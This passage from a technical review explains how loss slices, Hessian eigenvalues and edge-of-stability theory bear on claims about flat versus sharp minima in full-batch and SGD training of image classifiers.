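| Average curvature | 1 | 50.005 |
| Largest increase in a ball, ρ = 0.1 | 0.011 | 0.500 |
| Box measure of Keskar and colleagues, ε = 0.001 | 0.0008 | 0.0073 |
| Adaptive sharpness, ρ = 0.1 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| Relative flatness of the second layer | 1 | 1 |
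| Curvature in the variable ab | 1 | 1 |

### Which measure the evidence uses

Stability theory, which concerns the learning rates at which gradient descent diverges, uses the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian in the original weights. Rescaling the weights can change this eigenvalue without changing the function, but that is not a problem here because gradient descent updates a and b separately rather than their product. At a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent can settle at (1, 1) but not at (10, 0.1), even though both points give the same function.

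Plots of the loss along random directions, usually corrected for the size of the weights, mainly reflect average curvature. The plots by Geiping and colleagues therefore do not show whether the default model's largest eigenvalue is high or low.

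## What one-dimensional loss slices show and hide

Researchers can't plot the loss as a function of all 11 million weights, so they often plot a loss slice, which is the loss along one straight line through weight space. Geiping and colleagues give only loss slices as evidence that the default model is sharp. A slice in a random direction mainly reflects average curvature, so it usually misses the few steepest directions and can make a saddle point look like a minimum.

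### How to make a slice

Li, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*, describe the recipe that Geiping and colleagues follow:

1. Take the trained weights w and keep them fixed as the centre of the plot.
2. Draw a random direction d, with one number for every weight. Each number comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.
3. Rescale d one filter at a time. This step is called filter normalisation.
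4. Compute the loss at w + αd for a range of negative and positive values of α, and plot it against α.

A filter is a group of weights that together produce one output signal of a layer. Some filters in ResNet-18, for example, cover a 3-by-3 patch of 64 input channels and so have 576 weights. In a fully connected layer, the weights leading to one neuron count as a filter. Filter normalisation gives each filter's part of the direction, d_f, the same length as the filter's own weights, w_f:

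d_f ← d_f · ‖w_f‖ / ‖d_f‖

A filter with the two weights 3 and 4 has length 5. If the corresponding part of the random direction is (1, −1), which has length 1.41, normalisation rescales it to (3.54, −3.54), which also has length 5. Once every filter's part is rescaled this way, the whole direction is as long as the vector of all filter weights, so α = 0.1 moves the weights by 10% of their length.

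Filter normalisation is meant to correct for the effect of rescaling on curvature. Li and colleagues leave the batch normalisation parameters unchanged along the line.

### The slices of full-batch models

Geiping and colleagues open their paper with two slices side by side. The slice of a full-batch model trained for longer, with clipping and the gradient penalty, is much wider than the narrow slice of the default model.

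A later series of slices shows models trained with SGD, unmodified full-batch GD, and fully modified full-batch GD. Geiping and colleagues describe the unmodified model, whose accuracy was 20 points lower, as noticeably sharper than the SGD model. They say the fully modified model has the same qualitative properties as the SGD model.

Each plot uses a single random direction with filter normalisation. Another direction could give a somewhat different curve, and the plots do not show how different.

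Batch normalisation is in evaluation mode, which means it uses running averages stored during training instead of the mean and spread of the current block of images. The weights change along a slice but the stored averages do not, so the signals drift away from their standard spread. This mismatch can cause part of the rise in the loss.

The mismatch can be severe. In *Investigating generalization capabilities of neural networks by means of loss landscapes*, Gabdullin (2024) plotted the loss of ResNet-18 and several other networks over a very wide range of weights. In evaluation mode, the loss of ResNet-18 along random directions grew so large that the plot was useless, even with filter normalisation. In training mode the plots looked normal. Gabdullin argues that training mode gives the more meaningful picture, but concedes that networks are used in evaluation mode. The mismatch should be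 smaller in a narrow plot, because the stored averages are still nearly right close to the centre. Since Geiping and colleagues used evaluation mode throughout, the mismatch affects all of their models, though not necessarily to the same degree.

Finally, the default model is not at a minimum, so its slice does not show the shape of the loss around a solution.

### What the centre of a slice measures

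Close to the trained weights, the loss along the line is approximately

L(w + αd) ≈ L(w) + α dᵀ∇L(w) + ½α² dᵀH d

The second term is the slope at the centre and the third is the curvature.

A random slice hides almost all of the slope. Li and colleagues note that two random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, with the cosine of the angle between them typically about √(2/(πn)) in size, where n is the number of weights. For the 11 million weights of ResNet-18, this is 0.00024, so the slope along a random line is typically less than a four-thousandth of the slope along the gradient. The curve can therefore appear to reach its lowest point at the centre while the loss falls steeply in another direction, which is why the slice of the default model can look like a valley even though training could still have lowered the loss considerably.

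The curvature in a random unit direction is Tr(H)/n on average, so each slice estimates the average curvature from a single sample. Böttcher and Wheeler (2022), in *Visualizing High-Dimensional Loss Landscapes with Hessian Directions*, derive the trace from the individual entries of the Hessian H. The curvature along d, dᵀH d, is the sum of Hᵢⱼdᵢdⱼ over all pairs of weights. The entries of d are independent and have mean zero, so the terms with different i and j average to zero, and only the diagonal entries of H remain.

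Filter normalisation changes the weighting. A filter with n_f weights gets a random part with squared length ‖w_f‖², spread evenly on average over its n_f weights. The cross terms between filters still average to zero, so

expected curvature = Σ (‖w_f‖² / n_f) · Tr(H_f), summed over all filters

where H_f contains the second derivatives within filter f. The factor ‖w_f‖²/n_f is the filter's mean squared weight. Curvature in a filter with large weights therefore counts for more than the same curvature in a filter with small ones. If batch normalisation follows the filter, halving its weights makes its curvature four times as large and its mean squared weight four times as small, and the two effects cancel.

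The model with two weights and loss ½(ab − 1)² illustrates the effect of normalisation. Each weight is its own filter, so the normalised direction is either (a, b) or (a, −b), up to an overall sign. At both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), the curvature is 4 along (a, b) and 0 along (a, −b), with an average of 2, although the sharpness is 2 at the first point and 100.01 at the second. Normalisation has therefore removed the effect of rescaling on the slices, but a single slice would show a curvature of either 4 or 0 rather than the average.

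These formulas are accurate only near the centre of the plot. Farther out, the apparent width of a valley depends on the shape of the loss over a long distance as well as on the Hessian at w.

### When slices and sharpness disagree

Suppose two networks, each with a million weights, are at a minimum. The first network's Hessian has one eigenvalue of 1,000, and the rest are 0. The second network's Hessian has eigenvalues that are all 1.

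| | One eigenvalue of 1,000, the rest zero | All eigenvalues equal to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpness | 1,000 | 1 |
| Expected curvature of a random unit slice | 0.001 | 1 |
| Expected loss increase for a random move of length 1 | 0.0005 | 0.5 |
| Largest loss increase for a move of length 1 | 500 | 0.5 |

A random slice reverses the order given by sharpness. Drawing more random directions would not correct this, because the steep direction adds, on average, only a millionth of its curvature to the curvature along a random slice.

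Sampling more directions would still improve the estimate of the average curvature. In the first network, a slice's curvature is 1,000 times the squared component of its direction along the steep eigenvector, and this component varies a lot between draws. Half of all slices would have a curvature below about 0.00045, and one in ten would have a curvature below 0.00002. In the second network, every slice has a curvature of exactly 1.

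The reliability of a single slice therefore depends on how many large eigenvalues contribute to the trace. With one large eigenvalue, the standard deviation of the curvature across slices is 141% of the mean. With ten equal eigenvalues it is 45%, and with a hundred it is 14%. If a handful of eigenvalues dominate the Hessian of a trained network, a small difference between two single slices is weak evidence of a difference in sharpness.

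### Large and small batches with and without normalisation

Li and colleagues showed that an unnormalised plot can mislead. They trained a nine-layer network with batch normalisation on CIFAR-10, once with batches of 128 images and once with batches of 8,192, for the same number of epochs. They plotted the loss along the straight line between the two solutions.

Without weight decay, the small-batch solution lay in a wide valley and the large-batch solution in a narrow one, as the common view of flatness predicts. Adding weight decay made the large-batch solution look considerably flatter than the small-batch one. The small-batch solution had better test accuracy in both cases.

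The reversal came from the size of the weights. Without weight decay, the small-batch run ended with larger weights, which made its solution look flat. With weight decay, each update shrank the weights a little, and the small-batch run made 64 times as many updates as the large-batch run, so it ended with smaller weights, which made its solution look sharp. The default run and the SGD run of Geiping and colleagues differ by a factor of 390 in the number of updates, so comparing them without normalisation could lead to the same error.

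When Li and colleagues drew a separate slice around each solution, in a random direction with filter normalisation, most of the difference in sharpness disappeared. The large-batch solutions still looked slightly sharper, and they had higher test errors. Normalising whole layers instead of single filters worked less well. In one case it made a solution look flatter than another that had a lower test error.

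Li and colleagues chose filter normalisation partly because its plots agree with test error, which makes the method less useful as independent evidence that flat solutions generalise better. The case for filter normalisation as a correction for weight size is stronger, because it follows from the algebra rather than from test results.

### Saddle points that look like minima

A one-dimensional slice has only one curvature at its centre, so it cannot show both the upward and the downward directions of a saddle point. Two-dimensional plots along two random directions could in principle show a saddle, but they usually don't.

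Böttcher and Wheeler plotted random two-dimensional slices through a saddle of an artificial loss whose upward and downward curvatures all had the same strength. When there were as many upward as downward directions, about a quarter of the plots failed to show the saddle. When there were somewhat more upward directions, only about 0.5% of 10,000 plots showed it, and the rest usually looked like a minimum. Large curvatures of opposite sign can also cancel, which makes a steep saddle look flat.

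Plots along random directions also looked like minima for two image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 with SGD, even though the Hessian of each had negative eigenvalues. For ResNet-56, which has 855,770 weights, the largest eigenvalue was 5,007.9 and the most negative was −16.4. Along a random unit direction, the largest eigenvalue contributes about 0.006 to the curvature on average and the most negative contributes about −0.00002, so the plot doesn't show the downward curvature. For DenseNet-121, the corresponding eigenvalues were 1,937.5 and −109.1.

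Böttcher and Wheeler propose plotting the loss along eigenvectors of the Hessian instead. Their method needs only Hessian-vector products. It first finds the eigenvalue of largest magnitude, which is usually positive in a trained network. Subtracting this value from every eigenvalue makes the most negative one the largest in magnitude, so the same procedure can then find it. A plot with the two corresponding eigenvectors as axes clearly shows the saddle.

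For DenseNet-121, such a plot also showed that moving only about 0.2 from the trained weights along the downward direction lowered the training loss by more than a factor of ten. The test loss at that point was high, so the move would have made the network worse on new images.

Li and colleagues recognized part of this problem. They point out that any dip or ridge in a slice must also exist in the full loss, but a slice that curves upward everywhere shows only that upward curvature dominates on average. To check their two-dimensional plots, they computed the extreme eigenvalues of the Hessian across them. In regions that looked like smooth bowls, the negative eigenvalues were small compared with the positive ones, and for a DenseNet they were less than 1% as large over a large area. In Böttcher and Wheeler's figures, the ratio is 0.3% for ResNet-56 but 5.6% for DenseNet-121. A smooth bowl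 in a random plot therefore often describes the dominant curvature fairly well, but it does not rule out important directions of downward curvature.

### A basin in most directions and a cliff in the worst one

Language models are an extreme example of the difference between random and worst-case directions. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) examined three models with 7 or 8 billion weights. They moved the weights along a random direction and measured scores on tests of general knowledge, mathematics, coding and safety.

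The scores formed a basin along random directions, staying almost constant near the centre and then collapsing. For Qwen2.5-7B, the coding score was 0.88 at the original weights and 0.86 after adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.0015 to every weight. It fell to 0.54 at 0.0045 and to zero at 0.006. Different random directions gave nearly identical curves. The basin was wider in larger models and barely present in a model with half a billion weights.

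Chen and colleagues then searched for the worst direction by repeatedly adjusting a direction to raise the loss as much as possible, while keeping its length the same as that of a random one. Even the smallest plotted step along this direction destroyed all the abilities they tested, in every model.

The floor of the basin is level partly because each test question counts as right or wrong, so small changes in the model's probabilities need not affect the score. When Chen and colleagues used a measure based on those probabilities, the curve was smooth. They argue that the basin is more than a rounding effect, because the wording of the answers often changed within it while the final answers stayed correct.

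These plots show test scores rather than training loss, and the models are far larger than ResNet-18, so the widths do not carry over to image classifiers. The contrast between directions is expected from the algebra of slices. With billions of dimensions, a random direction has almost no component along any particular steep direction, so nearly identical results from several random directions do not show how steep the steepest direction is.

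### Lines that join two sets of weights

Some slices use a line between two known points instead of a random direction. For weights w₀ and w₁, the plot shows the loss at

(1 − α)w₀ + αw₁

as α goes from 0 to 1. The end points may be two different solutions, as in the first experiment by Li and colleagues, or the initial and final weights of one training run.

The curvature of a one-dimensional loss plot between two points is the curvature of the loss along the line joining them, multiplied by the squared distance between them. It does not estimate average curvature. The same valley looks narrower if the other end of the line is farther away, and the usual plot does not correct for the size of the weights.

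These plots can show how a model changes along the chosen line. Chen and colleagues plotted scores along the line from a language model to a version fine-tuned for ten steps on harmful examples. The safety score collapsed quickly, while scores for other abilities held up. Plots along random directions had not shown this weakness.

Researchers have also used the loss along the line from initial to final weights to judge how hard training was. On small networks this loss often falls steadily, and early work took that as a sign that the task was easy to optimise. Vlaar and Frankle (2021), in *What Can Linear Interpolation of Neural Network Loss Landscapes Tell Us?*, tested whether the shape of the curve is related to final accuracy. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with SGD, changed one part of the training setup at a time, and usually averaged results over ten runs.

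With the standard settings, the test loss stayed on a plateau for most of the line and dropped suddenly near the end. Other settings produced either a steady fall or a barrier, a stretch where the loss rises.

| Change to training | Test loss along the line | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Start from weights trained on ImageNet, a larger image dataset | Steady fall | Higher |
| Use fewer training images | Steady fall | Lower |
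| Use less weight decay | Steady fall or barrier | Lower |
| Use more weight decay | Plateau | Lower |
| Fix the learning rate at 0.01 | Plateau | Higher than at 0.1 or 0.001 |
| Fix the learning rate at 0.1 or 0.001 | Steady fall | Lower than at 0.01 |

Both a steady fall in loss and a plateau can go with higher or lower accuracy, so no single row establishes a general rule. Vlaar and Frankle conclude that the shape of this line is not a reliable indicator of test accuracy. Their results also count against the idea that obstacles appear when training moves the weights a long way, because the largest learning rate moved the weights farthest and still gave a steady fall.

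Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Plateau in Monotonic Linear Interpolation*, explain how a plateau can arise even when training is easy. A network's score for each class is the sum of a signal, which depends on the image and the product of the weights in all layers, and a bias, which is a constant added by the last layer. If the initial weights are small, the signal in a network with r layers is about αʳ times its final strength at position α on the line, while the biases are α times their final values. In a ten-layer network at α = 0.7, the signal is at about 3% of its final strength and the biases are at 70%. The network therefore assigns every image to the class with the largest bias, and the error stays at the level of guessing until α is close to 1.

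Classes can end up with different biases even when they have the same number of training images. In the simplified model that Wang and colleagues analyse, the class the network learns last gets the largest bias. When they trained networks without biases, the plateau in the error became much shorter or disappeared. So a plateau can result from how the plot mixes two networks, and doesn't necessarily mean that training had to overcome an obstacle.

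### What the full-batch plots can support

Random slices are good for detecting large differences between loss landscapes. Li and colleagues, for example, compared 56-layer networks with and without skip connections, which pass a layer's input directly to a later layer. The networks without skip connections were harder to train, and their plots had steep walls and large irregular regions.

Slices can also be used to compare average curvature if the plots use the same normalisation, range and batch normalisation mode. It is better to measure the curvature than to judge it by eye. Böttcher and Wheeler fit a parabola to each slice over the short range from −0.05 to 0.05 and average the curvatures over many random directions. On their artificial losses, this average approached the true trace of the Hessian about as quickly as a standard method that requires Hessian-vector products.

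The plots by Geiping and colleagues are therefore reasonable evidence that the default model has a higher average curvature than the SGD model, after allowing for weight size. But much of this difference could come from the default model's poorer fit to its training images. For cross-entropy, the second derivative of the loss with respect to the correct class's score is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the network gives to that class. This is about 0.24 at the default run's typical probability of 59%, and about 120 times smaller, at 0.002, for SGD's 99.8%. The curvature with respect to the weights also depends on how strongly the scores respond to the weights, so it may not differ by the same factor. Still, a model can look sharp just because it has not fitted its training images.

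Slices of the better-trained models are easier to compare. The full-batch runs with clipping, with or without the gradient penalty, reached training losses close to SGD's, so a large difference in fit cannot explain a visible difference between these models' slices.

None of the slices can show the largest eigenvalue or confirm that a model is at a minimum rather than a saddle point. Both require eigenvalue calculations. Böttcher and Wheeler did these for a network with 7 million weights, so they should be feasible for ResNet-18.

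Slices also cannot establish cause. Geiping and colleagues say only that clipping and the penalty "correlate with a flatter landscape". The default run and the final model differ in the number of steps, the learning rate, clipping and the penalty. To test whether any of these differences affects accuracy by making the solution flatter, researchers would have to vary flatness while holding the rest of the training fixed.

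## How the learning rate limits sharpness

The learning rate limits how sharp a point full-batch GD can settle at. Without momentum, the limit is 2 divided by the learning rate. In many networks, the sharpness climbs to this limit during training and then stays close to it. Raising the learning rate can therefore keep GD out of sharp regions without random sampling.

### The stability threshold

For a single weight with loss ½aw², the slope is aw, so one step of GD gives

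wₖ₊₁ = wₖ − ηawₖ = (1 − ηa)wₖ

On a quadratic loss with curvature a, each gradient descent step with learning rate η multiplies the weight's displacement from the minimum by 1 − ηa. If ηa is between 0 and 1, the weight approaches the minimum from one side. If ηa is between 1 and 2, the factor is negative but smaller than 1 in size, so the weight jumps across the minimum at every step and lands closer each time. If ηa is greater than 2, the weight lands farther away each time and the loss grows exponentially. The curvature above which this happens, 2/η, is the stability threshold.

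A quadratic loss with many weights behaves this way separately along each eigenvector of the Hessian, so GD diverges if any eigenvalue is above the threshold. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur et al., 2021) illustrates this with eigenvalues of 20 and 1.

| | Learning rate 0.09 | Learning rate 0.11 |
|---|---|---|
| Stability threshold | 22.2 | 18.2 |
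| Factor per step where the curvature is 20 | −0.8 | −1.2 |
| Factor per step where the curvature is 1 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Distance after 20 steps where the curvature is 20 | 1% of the start | 38 times the start |
| Distance after 20 steps where the curvature is 1 | 15% of the start | 10% of the start |

The higher rate makes faster progress in the gently curved direction, but the run still fails because of the steep one.

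For losses that are not quadratic, the classical theory guarantees that if the sharpness never exceeds some number ℓ, each step with learning rate η lowers the loss by at least ½η(2 − ηℓ) times the squared length of the gradient (Damian, Nichani and Lee, 2022, *Self-Stabilization*). This amount is positive as long as ℓ is below 2/η. The usual advice is therefore to measure the sharpness and choose a learning rate small enough for it. This advice is hard to apply to neural networks, because the sharpness changes during training and the learning rate affects where it ends up.

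### Progressive sharpening and the edge of stability

Cohen and colleagues measured the sharpness, which is the largest Hessian eigenvalue, throughout full-batch training. Their main example is a small fully connected network trained with squared-error loss to classify 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. At a learning rate of 2/600, the threshold is 600. The sharpness dipped briefly at the start and then rose for the rest of training, a rise that Cohen and colleagues call progressive sharpening. The network reached 99% training accuracy before the sharpness reached 600.

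At a learning rate of 0.01, the threshold is only 200, and the sharpness did reach it. The weights then jumped back and forth along the top eigenvector by growing amounts, as they would on a quadratic loss. For about 200 steps the jumps were too small to affect the loss noticeably, and then the loss spiked. The loss then started falling again, unevenly, whereas on a quadratic loss the run would have diverged. Meanwhile the sharpness hovered at or just above 200, in the regime called the edge of stability.

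The learning rate stops the sharpness from rising even when the network could still reach sharper regions. In another run, Cohen and colleagues trained at a learning rate of 2/200 until the sharpness levelled off near 200, then cut the rate to 2/300 at step 6,000. The sharpness immediately began to rise again and stopped only when it reached the new edge of stability, at 300.

Progressive sharpening can be very large in standard networks. Cohen and colleagues trained a VGG with batch normalisation on the full CIFAR-10 training set, using a numerical method that closely approximates GD with infinitesimal steps. The sharpness rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6. To keep the sharpness below the threshold throughout, GD would need a learning rate under 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps. At a rate of 0.16, where the threshold is 12.5, GD trained the same network in 329 steps, about 50 times fewer,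 and avoided almost all of the sharpening.

The pattern held for eleven small architectures with two loss functions, for a transformer trained on text, and for two other standard image classifiers. It is weaker in wide or shallow networks and on easy data, where the sharpness may rise only a little. With ReLU activations, the sharpness sometimes starts to level off slightly below the threshold. With batch normalisation and very small steps, Cohen and colleagues sometimes found the expected value only when they measured the sharpness between successive positions of the weights.

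### Why sharpness often falls late in cross-entropy training

With the cross-entropy loss, the sharpness usually drops near the end of training. Cohen and colleagues explain this for two classes, where the Hessian is approximately the average over training images of

p(1 − p) · (∇h)(∇h)ᵀ

Here p is the probability that the network gives to the correct class, h is its output score, and ∇h is the gradient of that score with respect to the weights. Progressive sharpening keeps increasing the second factor. The first factor shrinks once the network classifies most images correctly, because GD can then lower the loss just by enlarging the scores. This decrease can outweigh the growth in the second factor.

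Geiping and colleagues train their image classifiers with cross-entropy, so low sharpness at the end of a run could mean that the learning rate kept the weights out of sharp regions, or only that the network had become very confident on its training images. Researchers would have to follow the sharpness over the whole run to tell these explanations apart.

### How GD stabilises itself

Damian and colleagues explained why gradient descent does not diverge at the edge of stability using the cubic term in the Taylor expansion of the loss, which involves third derivatives. A quadratic approximation cannot explain this because the curvature of a quadratic loss never changes.

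Think of the loss near the current weights as a valley with steep walls. If w is a point on the valley floor, u is the top eigenvector and x is the distance from the floor along u, the gradient is approximately

∇L(w + xu) ≈ ∇L(w) + xS·u + ½x²∇S

where S is the sharpness and ∇S is the direction in which it rises fastest. The first term moves the weights along the valley floor. The second makes them jump from wall to wall. It changes sign along with x, so its effects over two successive steps almost cancel. The third term contains x², which is never negative, so its effects add up. Since GD moves against the gradient, the third term shifts the weights toward lower sharpness, and it does so more strongly the wider the jumps become.

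A loss with two weights, ½sx² − s, shows the complete cycle. The curvature along x is s, and the term −s gives GD a reason to increase it. At a learning rate of 0.1, the threshold is 20 and the updates are

x ← (1 − 0.1s)x  and  s ← s + 0.1 − 0.05x²

Starting from x = 0.5 and s = 20, they give:

| Step | Size of x | Curvature s | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 20.0 | s rises past the threshold and the jumps grow |
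| 17 | 1.45 | 21.2 | The jumps are now wide enough to lower s |
| 26 | 2.97 | 19.7 | s is below the threshold, so the jumps shrink |
| 33 | 1.32 | 18.4 | The jumps are too small to hold s down |
| 53 | 0.18 | 20.0 | s passes the threshold again |

The curvature along x stays within two units of 20 throughout the cycle, although nothing in the procedure measures it or adjusts the learning rate.

In general, the sharpness changes by about η(α − ½γx²) per step, where α measures how strongly descending the loss raises the sharpness and γ is the squared length of ∇S. The sharpness starts to fall once x² exceeds 2α/γ. In the example, α and γ both equal 1, so the sharpness in the table starts to fall when x passes √2 ≈ 1.41.

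Damian and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, GD at the edge of stability stays close to the path of an algorithm that minimises the loss while keeping the sharpness at or below 2/η. Their analysis assumes that progressive sharpening occurs and that only one eigenvalue is at the threshold, with the second clearly below it. In practice, several eigenvalues often reach the threshold together. Progressive sharpening depends on the loss, but self-stabilisation doesn't require any special property of neural networks.

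### The central flow

Several eigenvalues at the threshold make the jumps interact, and the detailed motion can become chaotic. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, avoid this problem by following only the average position of the weights. With one eigenvalue at the threshold, the average position moves according to

dw/dt = −η[∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w)]

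where σ² is the average of x², and one unit of t is one step. They call this path the central flow. The average of x² is unknown at first, but only one value keeps the sharpness exactly at the threshold, namely 2α/γ. Substituting it removes from the gradient the part that would raise the sharpness, so the average position slides along the boundary of the region where the sharpness is at most 2/η. A more general version of the equation covers any number of eigenvalues, including none, in which case it reduces to ordinary descent with infinitesimal steps.

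The central flow explains how training can progress while the loss rises and falls. The loss at the average position always falls or stays level. The loss at the actual weights is higher, by about σ²/η on average, because the weights jump between the valley walls rather than staying on the floor. Lowering the learning rate late in training lets the weights settle toward the floor, which accounts for part of the drop in loss that follows.

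A higher learning rate moves the weights faster along their path and shrinks the region in which they can stay. Shrinking this region changes which solution training finds.

The evidence for the central flow was at first mainly numerical. In tests on several architectures, the flow closely predicted the weights, the size of the jumps and the smoothed loss. It was less accurate at large learning rates, and loss spikes, which were more common with cross-entropy, could also make its predictions less accurate. Image classifiers trained at high rates with cross-entropy, like those of Geiping and colleagues, are therefore a hard case for the central flow.

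Two papers from 2026 give the central flow a firmer mathematical basis. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (Berthier, 2026) writes the loss as a steep valley plus a gentle slope along it, where a small number ε sets the strength of the slope. As ε approaches zero, the path of GD approaches the central flow. The motion then has three very different timescales: the weights jump between the valley walls at every step, the self-stabilisation cycle takes on the order of 1/√ε steps, and movement along the valley takes on the order of 1/ε steps. If ε is 0.0001, these timescales are 1, 100 and 10,000 steps.

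The derivation is formal, meaning that Berthier matches terms of the same size without proving that the remaining error stays small. It also assumes that the limiting path stays in the region where the sharpness is at most 2/η, and Berthier notes that this fails for some artificial losses. A cubic term in one of his examples makes the cycles shrink over time, as they tend to in real networks. The simpler two-weight example above lacks such a term, and its second cycle is larger than its first.

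Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, start from a function of two successive positions, w and w′:

L(w) + L(w′) − ‖w − w′‖²/(2η)

All derivatives of this function are zero in two situations: when GD has stopped moving, and when it jumps forever between the same two points, which is the simplest form of the edge of stability. Regis and Chewi use this function to derive both the central flow and an alternative called rod flow, which tracks the midpoint of two successive positions and the distance between them. Rod flow averages out only the jumps, so it still shows the self-stabilisation cycle, which the central flow also averages out. They also derive central flows for methods with momentum, which bring the theory closer to the training recipes used in practice.

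### The threshold in the experiment of Geiping and colleagues

Geiping and colleagues use Nesterov momentum, which changes the threshold. On a quadratic loss with curvature a and momentum β, the distance x from the minimum follows

xₖ₊₁ = (1 − ηa)[(1 + β)xₖ − βxₖ₋₁]

At the threshold, x jumps between two opposite values of equal size forever. Setting xₖ₊₁ and xₖ₋₁ both equal to −xₖ gives −1 = (1 − ηa)(1 + 2β), and therefore

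a = (1/η) · (2 + 2β)/(1 + 2β)

With no momentum, this threshold is again 2/η. With β = 0.9 it is 1.357/η, about a third lower. The older heavy-ball momentum, which computes the gradient at the current weights, has a threshold of (2 + 2β)/η, or 3.8/η at β = 0.9. Cohen and colleagues proved that GD diverges on a quadratic loss when the sharpness exceeds these thresholds, and in their experiments on neural networks the sharpness levelled off at them.

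Lee and Lee (2026) checked this in *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* with a batch size of 4,096. Heavy-ball and Nesterov momentum of 0.9 led to nearly the same sharpness at low learning rates. At high rates, the sharpness settled at a different level for each method, as the stability calculation predicts.

For the schedules of Geiping and colleagues, the formula gives the following thresholds.

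| Point in training | Learning rate | Calculated threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Default run, peak at step 5 | 0.1 | 13.6 |
| Default run, about halfway | 0.05 | 27.1 |
| Default run, step 250 | 0.007 | about 196 |
| Default run, end | 0 | No limit |
| 3,000-step run, peak | 0.4 | 3.4 |
| The same run, end | 0.1 | 13.6 |
| 3,000-step run at double the rate, peak | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| The same run, end | 0.2 | 6.8 |

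These figures are calculated, not measured. They show where gradient descent on a quadratic loss would become unstable at a constant learning rate. Geiping and colleagues report sudden spikes in the loss during full-batch training and link them to the edge of stability. The spikes are indirect evidence that some of their runs reached the threshold.

300 steps may have been too few for the default run to reach its sharpness threshold. In an example from Damian and colleagues, a small network trained at a rate of 0.02 took about 2,200 steps to reach its threshold of 100. The default run's threshold is much lower at the peak rate, so its sharpness has less far to rise. A closer comparison is the VGG that Cohen and colleagues trained at a rate of 0.16, which had a threshold of 12.5 and finished training in 329 steps. But that is a different network, and it was trained without the default run's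 momentum and decaying learning rate.

The limit also disappears at the end of the default run, because the learning rate decays to zero. The sharpness doesn't necessarily become very large, since the last 50 steps account for less than 1% of the learning rate summed over the whole run, and the weights have little chance to move into sharper regions. The SGD baseline's learning rate also decays to zero, but the baseline takes 390 times as many steps, so its sharpness has much more time to rise with the threshold.

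The longer full-batch runs limit sharpness much more tightly through most of training, and their learning rates never fall to zero. If ResNet-18 starts with a sharpness similar to the VGG's 6.3, a threshold of 3.4 or 1.7 would require the sharpness to fall below its initial value. Lee and Lee observed that progressive sharpening did not occur when the learning rate was high enough to hold the sharpness below its starting level. The 400-step warm-up gives the network time to adjust, since the threshold is still 13.6 at step 100.

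Two features of these runs weaken the calculation. Gradient clipping shortens some steps, so the effective learning rate is sometimes lower than the nominal one. With batch normalisation, larger weights mean lower curvature, so sharpness could stay below a low threshold partly because the weights grew, without the learned function becoming any flatter.

### SGD at the same learning rate

At the same learning rate, SGD usually ends up with lower sharpness than full-batch GD. In *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026) measured the gap on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, training without momentum at a learning rate of 0.01, which gives a threshold of 200. The values below are for the squared-error loss.

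| Network | Full-batch GD | SGD, batch size 50 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 207.8 | 190.8 | 17.0 |
| Convolutional | about 202 | about 131 | about 71 |

At a batch size of 1,000, the fully connected network's sharpness was 207.4, almost the same as with the full batch.

Liao and colleagues explain the gap by extending the theory of self-stabilisation. For the sharpness to stay level, x² still has to average 2α/γ. Under full-batch GD, only instability can keep the jumps that wide, so the sharpness has to stay around the threshold. Under SGD, gradient noise adds to the jumps at every step. The average of x² would grow too large unless the jumps shrank a little between these additions, and they shrink only when the sharpness is below the threshold. Working out the balance gives

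gap = ηγσᵤ²/(4α)

where σᵤ² is the variance of the gradient noise along the top eigenvector. This variance is inversely proportional to the batch size, so halving the batch should double the gap. In the experiments, the gap grew somewhat faster, by a factor of about 2.4. The product of γ and the noise variance tracked the gap across batch sizes, but the absolute prediction is less secure because it is sensitive to how one measures α.

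Full-batch GD can also reach the lower sharpness found under SGD if the learning rate is higher. The convolutional network's sharpness of 131 under SGD is the threshold for full-batch GD at a learning rate of about 0.015 instead of 0.01. In the longer runs of Geiping and colleagues, raising the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.4 lowers the calculated threshold by 75%, more than the 35% reduction that small batches produced in the convolutional network. This comparison shows that the learning rate can affect sharpness at least as strongly as noise does, but not that the longer full-batch runs ended up flatter than the SGD baseline, because the two percentages come from different networks and losses.

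In the simplified network that Xu and colleagues solved, uneven label errors can lead SGD to sharper solutions, as measured by the trace of the Hessian, so the gap does not prove that SGD generally favours flat ones. For small learning rates, they treat SGD as if it minimised the loss plus a small multiple of the average squared length of the mini-batch gradients. This extra term makes SGD favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Full-batch GD does not favour any of them, because the full gradient is zero at each one. When Xu and colleagues switched a run from SGD to full-batch GD, its drift toward sharper solutions stopped.

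These two results are compatible because they concern different situations. Liao and colleagues describe training at the edge of stability, where noise strengthens a force that already lowers the sharpness. Xu and colleagues analyse the limit of very small learning rates, where the threshold is too high to matter and noise only selects among solutions that already fit the training data. Ordinary training may involve both effects. Cohen and colleagues found that under SGD the sharpness doesn't always settle at a fixed value, and nobody has a formula that predicts it from the learning rate and batch size alone.

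### Does gradient descent seek sharp regions?

GD moves in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Nothing in its update rule rewards sharpness, so GD does not seek it. Once the jumps grow wide, GD's self-stabilisation reduces the sharpness. On a quadratic loss, the sharpness never changes.

In most of the networks in these experiments, training drives sharpness up rather than merely allowing it to rise. While progressive sharpening lasts, the directions that lower the loss also lead to sharper regions. This tendency continues even while sharpness is level, as the renewed rise after a learning-rate cut shows. It comes from the model and its data rather than from the optimiser. Lee and Lee trained the same network with ten optimisers and found that, at low and moderate learning rates, sharpness followed nearly the same curve for all of them after correcting for average step length. The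 optimiser affected only the level at which the rise stopped.

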